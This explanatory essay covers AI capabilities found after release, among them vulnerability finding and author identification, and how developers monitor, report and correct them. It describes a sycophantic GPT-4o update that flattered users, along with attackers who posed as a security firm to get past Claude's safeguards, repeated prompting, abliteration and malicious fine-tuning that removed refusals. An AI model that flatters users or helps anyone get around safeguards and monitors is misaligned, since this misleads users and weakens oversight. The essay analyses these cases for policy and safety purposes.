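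This case supports the premise less than it seems to. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* identifies Alpöge as a mathematician at Anthropic as well as Harvard, so the discovery came from inside the company, about six weeks after outsiders got the model. It was also less surprising than a first success in research mathematics would have been, since OpenAI had announced in May that one of its models had helped solve an 80-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. Even so, the pace of progress surprised people at the companies. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, said the prospect of the Erdős result would have seemed laughable a month before.

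The journalist Kelsey Piper found a more worrying ability. On 17 April 2026, she reported that Claude Opus 4.7, then a new model, had named her as the author of text she had never published. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) quotes Piper as saying that she keeps secret tests for AI models and reveals each one only when a model passes it. To rule out a leak from her account, Piper had a friend repeat the test on another computer and also ran it through the API.

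The next day, Stevens (2026), a self-described very minor internet personality, repeated the experiment successfully in *Claude knows who you are*. But Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) found that other models did less well and that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names.

Piper's post shows when one model passed one test, but the underlying ability is older. A raw version of GPT-4, one OpenAI had not trained as a chat assistant, had firmly attributed a draft to the researcher Eric Drexler while he was using it. After Piper's report, another writer found that existing OpenAI and Google models could also name him from three paragraphs, though they failed on essays he had written as a teenager. The ability can also do harm. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper writes that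 anonymity protects outcasts, as it protected gay people for most of American history.

### Had users overlooked a talent for finding security flaws?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The company showcased several software flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker take over a machine through its file-sharing service.

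AISLE, which sells AI software for finding and fixing such flaws, tested whether existing models could spot the same ones. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes the experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. His team isolated the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw and gave it to eight models. They told the models that the function handled network data and that a certain length field came from the sender, then asked for a security assessment. Each model got one request and no tools.

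All eight models, most of them open-weight, found the flaw. The function copied a credential into an area of memory with about 90 bytes free but accepted credentials of up to 400 bytes, so a sender could overwrite about 300 bytes past the end of that area. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

The models did much worse on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, even though the prompt hinted at where to look. The larger GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the whole chain of errors, and Kimi K2 reconstructed part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, labeled the code robust.

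Chase Brower, a reader, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort's team repeated the test three times on each of six models. GPT-OSS-120b identified the repaired code as safe all three times, Qwen3 32B twice and Codestral once. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 never did.

The false alarms matter because a program that calls all code unsafe would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 functions in a large program are flawed, and a model flags all 10 along with half of the sound ones. Only about one in 500 of its 5,005 alarms is real. A user who checks them in random order will probably give up long before reaching a real flaw.

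*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning products, made the task more natural. It gave five models the entire file and asked them to find the vulnerability, with eight attempts per model. No model gave a fully correct account of either flaw. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism in two attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven, but only after naming a different bug. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right function, since both models identified the FreeBSD flaw's location and part of its mechanism in all eight attempts when given only that function.

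A third company got better results from some of the same models. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw for less than $30 per file. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. It had missed that flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. The two companies set up the model differently, and someone who saw only one set of results would have misjudged what it could do.

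Fort answered the complaint about isolated code by building a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*. For each file in a program, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, a second request looks for flaws, and further requests try to remove false alarms. When the scanner examined the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs, and GPT-OSS-20b found it in two of three. Neither model raised a false alarm about it in three runs on the repaired version. Fort had tuned the prompts for memory errors of this general type, which a tester working before the announcement might not have thought to do. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed at first to have missed the flaw, but a re-run cast doubt on that result.

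Fort's team also ran the scanner on the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, using OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of reported flaws passed the automatic checks. The team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising and found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. All of that weekend's work cost less than $100 in model fees.

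The 26-year-old bug is the best evidence that users had overlooked a capability. Once the team knew about the bug, they tried other models on the same file, and GPT-OSS-20b found it in all three runs. OpenAI had published that model in August 2025, so for eight months anyone could have used it to find the bug, but apparently nobody had reported doing so. However, the scanner did not exist during those months. Somebody had to invent a way to get the model to do the work, as with the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed.

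The broader ability was already known. AISLE had been using AI to find flaws since mid-2025, and outsiders had validated more than 180 of its discoveries. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, says that models showed sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort counts eight FreeBSD security advisories in April 2026. Three came from AISLE and three from Carlini, the author of the chess experiments, who was by then using Claude at Anthropic. This count does not show how hard each flaw was to find.

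The change in April seems to have been that people looked harder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations in May was 262 percent above its 2025 level. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the new model's skill from that of the surge in spending. It concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but that Mythos was a clear advance in exploiting them. AISLE's experiments do not contradict the conclusion about exploitation, because Fort's team never asked a model to build and run a working attack.

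Specialists had known for months that models could find flaws, but had not discovered how good cheap models were at it. Users had access to the models but lacked a good enough reason to spend time and money on a systematic search until Anthropic's announcement gave them one.

### Why the record favours quick discoveries

The cases vary a good deal, and in most of them the developer's own knowledge is uncertain.

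| Ability and model | Available to users | First public report | Who found it | Did the developer know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3 | June 2020 | July 2020; main paper in January 2022 | API users and AI Dungeon players | Apparently not |
| Legal chess, ChatGPT | November 2022 | By about spring 2023 | An online commenter | Unknown |
| Strong chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 18 September 2023 | By 19 September 2023 | People online | Unknown |
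| Finding a 26-year-old bug, GPT-OSS-20b | August 2025 | April 2026 | AISLE | Unknown |
| Naming an author, Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | A journalist | Unknown |
| Jacobian counterexample, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 20 July 2026 | An Anthropic mathematician | An employee found it |
| Historical ciphers, GPT-6 Astra and others | By September 2026 | From mid-September 2026 | Mostly amateurs | Unknown |

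The delays range from a day to eight months, or to 19 months if the discovery of step-by-step reasoning is dated to the academic paper. An average would mean little because it would leave out the capabilities that users have yet to find. Three of the seven cases also involve models that became available in 2026, and a model released six months ago cannot yet provide an example of a two-year delay (statisticians call this right truncation).

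The average delay among capabilities that users have already found can understate how long discovery takes. Suppose a model has many hidden capabilities, and each one still hidden has the same chance of being found in any given month. If the average delay is 24 months, users will have found 1 − e^(−3/24), or about 12 percent, after three months, and those finds will have taken 1.5 months on average. If the average delay is two months, users will have found about 78 percent after three months, in 1.1 months on average. An observer who sees only the discoveries will find similar average delays in both cases, although most of the capabilities are still hidden in the first case and most have been found in the second.

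The fastest discoveries also came from people who already had a test. Piper had a private one for new models, chess players had been trying earlier versions of GPT, and Tomokiyo had a list of ciphers. Finding step-by-step reasoning and the ChatGPT prompt instead required someone to think of an odd way of asking. This weakens the case for relying on users, because a developer could have borrowed the existing tests before release, including Piper's, which takes a few minutes.

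People probably found these abilities so fast because each user could tell within minutes whether the model had succeeded. Piper knew who had written the text, so she saw at once that the model could name an anonymous author. A chess program rejects an illegal move immediately, and a correctly decoded letter makes sense. Most of these abilities are harmless, but that probably doesn't explain the speed, because naming an anonymous author can do real damage and Piper still discovered that ability quickly.

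A dangerous skill in biology may give no such signal. Suppose a model suggests a change to a laboratory procedure that would make a virus easier to grow. Most users could not tell whether the suggestion was correct or a plausible mistake, and even an expert might need weeks of laboratory work to be sure. Thousands of people could see the answer without anyone recognising what the model had done. This difficulty would also hold back an untrained attacker, but it would be less of an obstacle to a trained biologist with a laboratory, who could test the suggestion without telling anyone.

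## Does the developer learn of a discovery, and can it act in time?

Whether the developer learns of a discovery depends largely on what the finder wants. A hobbyist who gets a chatbot to play good chess will probably post the games the same evening, but a criminal who gets one to write convincing fake letters from a bank will keep quiet, because publicity would lead the developer to fix the problem.

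If the hobbyist's discovery is dangerous, posting it publicly ends the detection lag but also gives the technique to everyone who reads the post, so the daily harm may rise just as the developer starts to respond. A secret technique has fewer users, but they may be able to use it for much longer.

### Looking for users who keep quiet

The developer of a hosted model can search its traffic for misuse that nobody reports. Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of forbidden use. A classifier can be fast enough to stop an answer before the user sees it, but someone has to decide beforehand what it should look for.

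OpenAI designed its early monitoring around the misuse it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model for writing code. It had to adapt that monitoring as other kinds of misuse appeared. OpenAI acknowledged that it took longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy covering it.

Hidden capabilities are even harder to detect, because developers don't build classifiers for a kind of help they don't think the model can give. A classifier that covers a whole subject, such as work on dangerous viruses, avoids part of this difficulty because it flags requests whether or not the developer believes the model can answer them well.

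The volume of traffic also limits how much people can check. If a service gets a billion requests a day and its classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, the classifier will raise about a million false alarms a day. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangers that emerge after release, lists this kind of overload among the main difficulties of monitoring, and adds that skilled attackers may evade the usual monitors altogether.

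Developers can also look for patterns across many users without reading individual conversations. In 2024, Anthropic described a tool for this called Clio. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details, and software groups similar summaries. Analysts see a description of a group only if it covers enough separate accounts. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation.

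This method is better than a classifier for finding hidden capabilities because nobody has to name the behaviour in advance. But the minimum group size that protects users' privacy could also hide a dangerous use that only two or three people have discovered.

When a flag or pattern looks serious, investigators examine the account's history and search for other accounts that the same people control. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such investigation. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It published the report on 13 November.

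Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. To get past the model's safeguards, they split the work into tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic already knew that its models could help with hacking, so the case involved a known ability used on a new scale. The ten days cover only the response, not the time the operation had run before anyone noticed it.

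An investigation like this depends on records, which developers don't keep for every customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered some business customers zero data retention, which means the company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer can't reconstruct a month later what the customer was doing. Without that history, an operation made up of tasks that each look innocent would be especially hard to recognise.

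A developer may also struggle to identify people who use its model through another company's product, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. It knows which company is sending the requests, but it may need that company to check its customers' identities and share the results.

### Can an outsider report a find?

An honest user who finds something worrying can report it to the developer, sometimes for money. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting safety problems, alongside its existing one for security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The new bounty covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties on particular harms, such as biological risk.

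A hidden capability doesn't fit easily into OpenAI's public programme. If a chemist discovers that a model gives unusually good advice on making a toxin, none of the programme's main categories clearly covers the discovery. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have specific remedies, but the chemist may not know of any remedy.

OpenAI's programme also accepts a report of a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks someone else's AI agent, only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold keeps out flukes, but it would also exclude an attack that works once in a thousand tries, which could still hurt many people if the attacker can easily repeat it.

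Outside testers may also face legal trouble, because tests for dangerous behaviour can break a company's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered independent evaluators comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged their work.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would stop bringing charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, as Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty company HackerOne said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

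HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary safe harbour in January 2026 to fill the gap. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, to exempt them from some terms of use, and to support them if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. The safe harbour covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so someone testing the same prompt on five developers' models would be fully covered only if all five had adopted it.

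Developers also set conditions on outside testing. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic lets outsiders do only what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists and asks them to coordinate the timing of any publication with the company. OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network from applicants, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year. The network is unlikely to include people like the AI Dungeon players who discovered step-by-step reasoning by accident.

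Even experienced researchers often don't know where to report an AI flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know about the reporting options available, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and most had no separate field for the model's version, which a developer may need in order to fix the problem.

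A flaw that affects several models is harder to report. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat its competitors', but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with one another. Whoever finds the flaw therefore has to fill in a form for each company. If they report it to only one, that company may fix it while its competitors remain unaware.

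Longpre and colleagues' solution, FLARE-AI, is a single form that can send a report to many developers, government agencies and incident databases at once. It has only six required fields. Early questions establish whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could exploit it. The form also directs anyone reporting child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities, because possessing or submitting such evidence may be illegal.

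The reporting form accepts every kind of flaw, including hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, an approach that draws on a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues. This should make it easier to report a hidden capability. The team tried early versions with security researchers who had found real flaws, but has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also can't help when people don't want to report what they found.

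### What must developers tell the authorities?

Developers of the most advanced models now have to report some incidents to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to the legal text on Counsel Stack, it requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports, but the office doesn't have to review them.

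The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

A voluntary code of practice turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies that sign the code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code allows more time for other incidents.

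| Rule | Incident | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

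These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't directly shorten the detection lag. A developer could also meet a reporting deadline without having fixed anything.

The reporting duties mostly apply once something has gone badly wrong. California's law covers catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A company that learns its model is unexpectedly good at fraud would generally not have to report it.

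*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI that year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The EU's rules may also leave gaps. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* argues that the code doesn't make clear which incidents are serious enough to report.

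Other developers may learn little from the reports. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish annual anonymised summaries. A developer whose model has the same weakness as a competitor's could wait many months for a summary and still not recognise the problem from it. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

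If a developer refuses to withdraw a dangerous hosted model, the European Commission may now be able to make it do so. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, began a year later.

### How can a developer correct a hosted model?

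O'Brien and colleagues published the most detailed early plan for correcting a model after release. It draws on how computer security teams respond to attacks, and it applies only to models whose developer controls access to them. Under the plan, the developer prepares its tools and decides who has authority to use them, monitors the model, makes a correction when needed, and then repairs the model and reviews what went wrong.

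They describe five kinds of correction:

- **User restrictions** block particular people or groups, or limit access to approved customers.
- **Frequency limits** cap how many requests people can send or how many answers the model can produce.
- **Capability restrictions** filter dangerous answers, stop customers from training the model further, or reduce how much text it can process at once.
- **Use restrictions** forbid risky applications or cut off the model's access to tools such as a web browser.
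- **Shutdown** removes the model from the market or turns it off entirely.

The best choice depends on what the developer knows. Suppose attackers are using a hosted model to search for security flaws. The developer can ban their accounts without affecting anyone else if it has identified them, but it may have to limit everyone's use if it knows only that the attacks are happening. If each try has a 2 percent chance of success, as in the earlier example, cutting an attacker from a hundred tries a day to ten lowers the daily chance of finding the flaw from 87 to 18 percent. But the attacker will still have made a hundred tries after ten days, and someone with ten accounts could make them in one day, so the cap mainly gives the developer time for a better fix.

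O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their plan with an invented case of a hidden capability. A company raises the limit on how many requests users can send, which makes it practical to build agents that work for long periods. Journalists later find that one group has been using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company could have restored the old limit at any time, but it learns of the misuse only from the news. It then restores the limit for everyone except customers it had already approved for safety-critical work.

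A severe correction, such as withdrawing a model, can harm people who depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. They worry that companies will hesitate more once hospitals, banks and other businesses have built services around a model. A cautious company could also lose customers to a competitor. To make withdrawal easier, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies warn customers in contracts that it may happen and arrange fallback systems in advance.

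Since 2023, developers have adopted methods not on the original list. One is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. This can change the model's behaviour within hours without retraining it. Developers have also imposed restrictions before launch instead of waiting for an incident, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

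A company can shut down a model very quickly if nobody outside the company depends on it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. Correcting a model that hundreds of millions of people are using takes longer.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in unusual detail.

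Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they focused on its tone and style and did not explicitly call it sycophantic. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not test for it. The tests it did run mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions.

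OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. Staff monitored use and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they knew the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes Altman's post of Tuesday, 29 April, which said the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones.

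The detection lag was therefore about three days and the response lag about two, so users were exposed for roughly five days. The edited system prompt gave them some protection during the last two. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, so a great many people could have encountered the faulty version even in that short period.

The episode only partly supports the idea that users find what testers miss. The testers had noticed that something was wrong, and OpenAI released the update anyway. Users also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and these ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the part of training that had kept sycophancy in check. A person who enjoys being flattered may rate the answer highly instead of reporting a fault.

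OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before releases and would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes improve pre-release evaluation, so the company responded to the episode by relying less on discovery after release.

### The images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. In late December 2025, users began asking it to remove the clothes from pictures of real women and children. The requests surged on 31 December, after Musk posted an image Grok had made of him in a bikini.

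Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) measured the surge in Grok's image posts in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

The newspaper used AI models to examine 525,000 of the images, and people checked a selection of the results. It conservatively estimated that 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, also counted pictures of men and children. It classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images, or 65 percent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about three million of the 4.6 million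 images that Grok made over 11 days would be sexualised.

The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests a total of more than 23,000. With so few images, chance alone could put that estimate off by about a fifth in either direction, and it can be hard to judge a person's age from an image. Lawfare cites researchers who put the peak at 6,700 requests for undressed images an hour, but the newspaper's cautious total implies an average of more than 8,000 sexualised images an hour. The researchers may have used a narrower definition.

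On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain features, which greatly reduced the number of images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X added a further restriction on 14 January and said that nobody could now ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. When Conger and colleagues published their report on 22 January, Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still producing images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

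xAI probably learned of the images very quickly, because they appeared publicly on a network it owns. Women were demanding that people delete the pictures, and several governments opened investigations. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. The first limit came after about eight days and the second after two weeks, and neither closed the app or the website. The company presumably could have restricted the feature to paying users a week earlier, so the delay seems due more to unwillingness than to a lack of information or tools.

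OpenAI missed a change in GPT-4o's behaviour, and xAI built Grok's image editing deliberately, so neither case involved a hidden capability in the strict sense. Because anyone could see the problems, the developers probably detected them much sooner than they would detect an ability that only a few criminals knew about.

### How much harm can happen in the meantime?

When people can cause the same kind of harm again and again, the expected repeated harm H is the average daily harm h times the exposure window. Writing the window as the detection lag D plus the response lag R makes it possible to compare the two delays:

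H = h × (D + R)

Suppose criminals discover that a hosted model can imitate a bank's letters, and use it to cheat 40 people a day out of $500 each, a loss of $20,000 a day. If the developer learns of the fraud after 30 days and needs five more to stop it, victims lose $700,000 over the 35 days. Halving the time to detect the fraud would prevent $300,000 of those losses, compared with $50,000 for halving the time to stop it, so this developer should put its effort into monitoring.

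In the Grok case, a faster response would have made more difference. The newspaper's estimate averages about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If the rate was steady, an effective limit after three days instead of nine would have prevented about 1.2 million of these images.

The same calculation can show whether more testing is worthwhile. Suppose the developer of the letter-writing model had put the chance of such an ability at 10 percent before release. The expected harm from releasing the model would have been $70,000. A test with a 50 percent chance of finding the ability, if it existed, would have prevented $35,000 of expected harm. If the test cost $5,000, it would have been worth running even though the harm was neither fast nor catastrophic. Weak testing can therefore be a mistake even when users would eventually find the problem and the developer could fix it.

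Assuming that daily harm stays constant can also understate the harm from delay. Suppose losses from the fraud start at $20,000 a day but double every week as more criminals learn the technique. Over five weeks, the losses total about $4.3 million instead of $700,000, and more than half of them come in the last week.

An incomplete fix also lets harm continue. If a filter stops 90 percent of the original $20,000-a-day fraud, the remaining 10 percent still costs victims $2,000 a day. Over a year they lose $730,000, more than they lost before the filter existed. If the developer had published the model's weights, it could not have imposed even this filter on people running their own copies.

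## What changes when a model's weights are published?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer end the exposure window, even if users find a hidden capability within days and post about it immediately. The developer can release a corrected model and ask people to delete the old one, but anyone who wants the capability will keep their copy.

If the model that imitates a bank's letters were open-weight, the fraud would continue until banks changed how they confirm payments. If the discovery came on day 30, as before, and the banks needed another 180 days, victims would lose $4.2 million, six times as much as with the hosted model.

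### Why a correction does not reach the copies

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that open-weight models have "no undo button". Popular ones spread quickly. The Chinese developer Z.ai publishes its GLM models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The page for *GLM-5.3* showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions, which people can also download.

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but people with the weights can train the refusals away. They can also "abliterate" the model, which means editing its weights to suppress refusals. Researchers at the Combating Terrorism Center found almost no guardrails left on abliterated models. Sometimes users can get past refusals without changing the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally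 refused hacking tasks, testers asked again until it complied.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can monitor all of its use. A company that hosts the model for customers can monitor its own service, but a group running the model on its own machines leaves no records with the developer. Nobody could have detected the 2025 espionage campaign through Claude Code by monitoring use if the attackers had run their own copy of a model. It may therefore take much longer to learn that a criminal has found a hidden capability than it would with a hosted model.

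New techniques can make old copies of a model more capable. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of a common kind of memory flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. OpenAI hosted GPT-4 Turbo, so it could have responded, but the developer of an open-weight model could not have changed or withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

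Further training can also increase a model's capabilities. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. Both have the same base model, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training, the training that follows the main phase. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company had rewarded the model for finding flaws but had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting them.

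Everyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had a model that could be trained to be far better at hacking. A lone criminal probably couldn't have done that training, because Z.ai used a large collection of simulated workspaces and a great deal of computing power, but a government might have. Repeating tests as methods improve, as Clymer advises, would have revealed the danger, but by then nobody could have withdrawn GLM-5.2.

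### Why open-source software is different

People also copy and modify open-source software freely, yet its developers regularly fix dangerous flaws. When someone reports a flaw in a web browser, the developers publish a repaired version and most users install it. They have good reason to, because the flaw puts their own computers at risk.

A dangerous capability in an AI model usually harms someone other than the person running the model. A fraudster whose model writes convincing bank letters has no reason to install a version that refuses to write them. The comparison with software works better for faults that hurt the user. If an open-weight model gives a hospital wrong drug doses, the hospital will want the corrected version.

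Repairing software also has a weakness that AI models make worse. Developers of open-source programs often publish the code for a repair before the updated program reaches users, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the repair. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, its researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can ship repairs sooner, but Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3's weights, can't take the model back from attackers who have downloaded them.

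### Stolen weights

If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, the thief has an open-weight model. The developer can ban accounts, add filters or shut the service down for all its users, but none of this affects the stolen copy.

Testers usually have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model that don't refuse requests. Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers with leaked weights are on nearly the same footing as the testers. If a developer's case for safety relies on the testers' advantages, it also relies on keeping the weights secure. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed that determined governments could already steal the most advanced models.

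Theft of a model's weights is less harmful than publication in one respect, since only one group gets the model. But it can be harder to respond to, because the developer may not know about it. Users of the hosted model may even help the thief by publishing better ways to use it, which the thief can try on the stolen copy even if the developer blocks them on its own servers.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

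A developer can't correct a model after publishing its weights, so it has more reason to look for the worst case beforehand. OpenAI did this before it published GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-OSS-20b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

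The team imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, researchers trained the model to search the web while it worked and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

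The team compared the result with o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. In the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, and also compared their model with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

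| Test | Fine-tuned GPT-OSS against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that people rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions about the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
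| Outside biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
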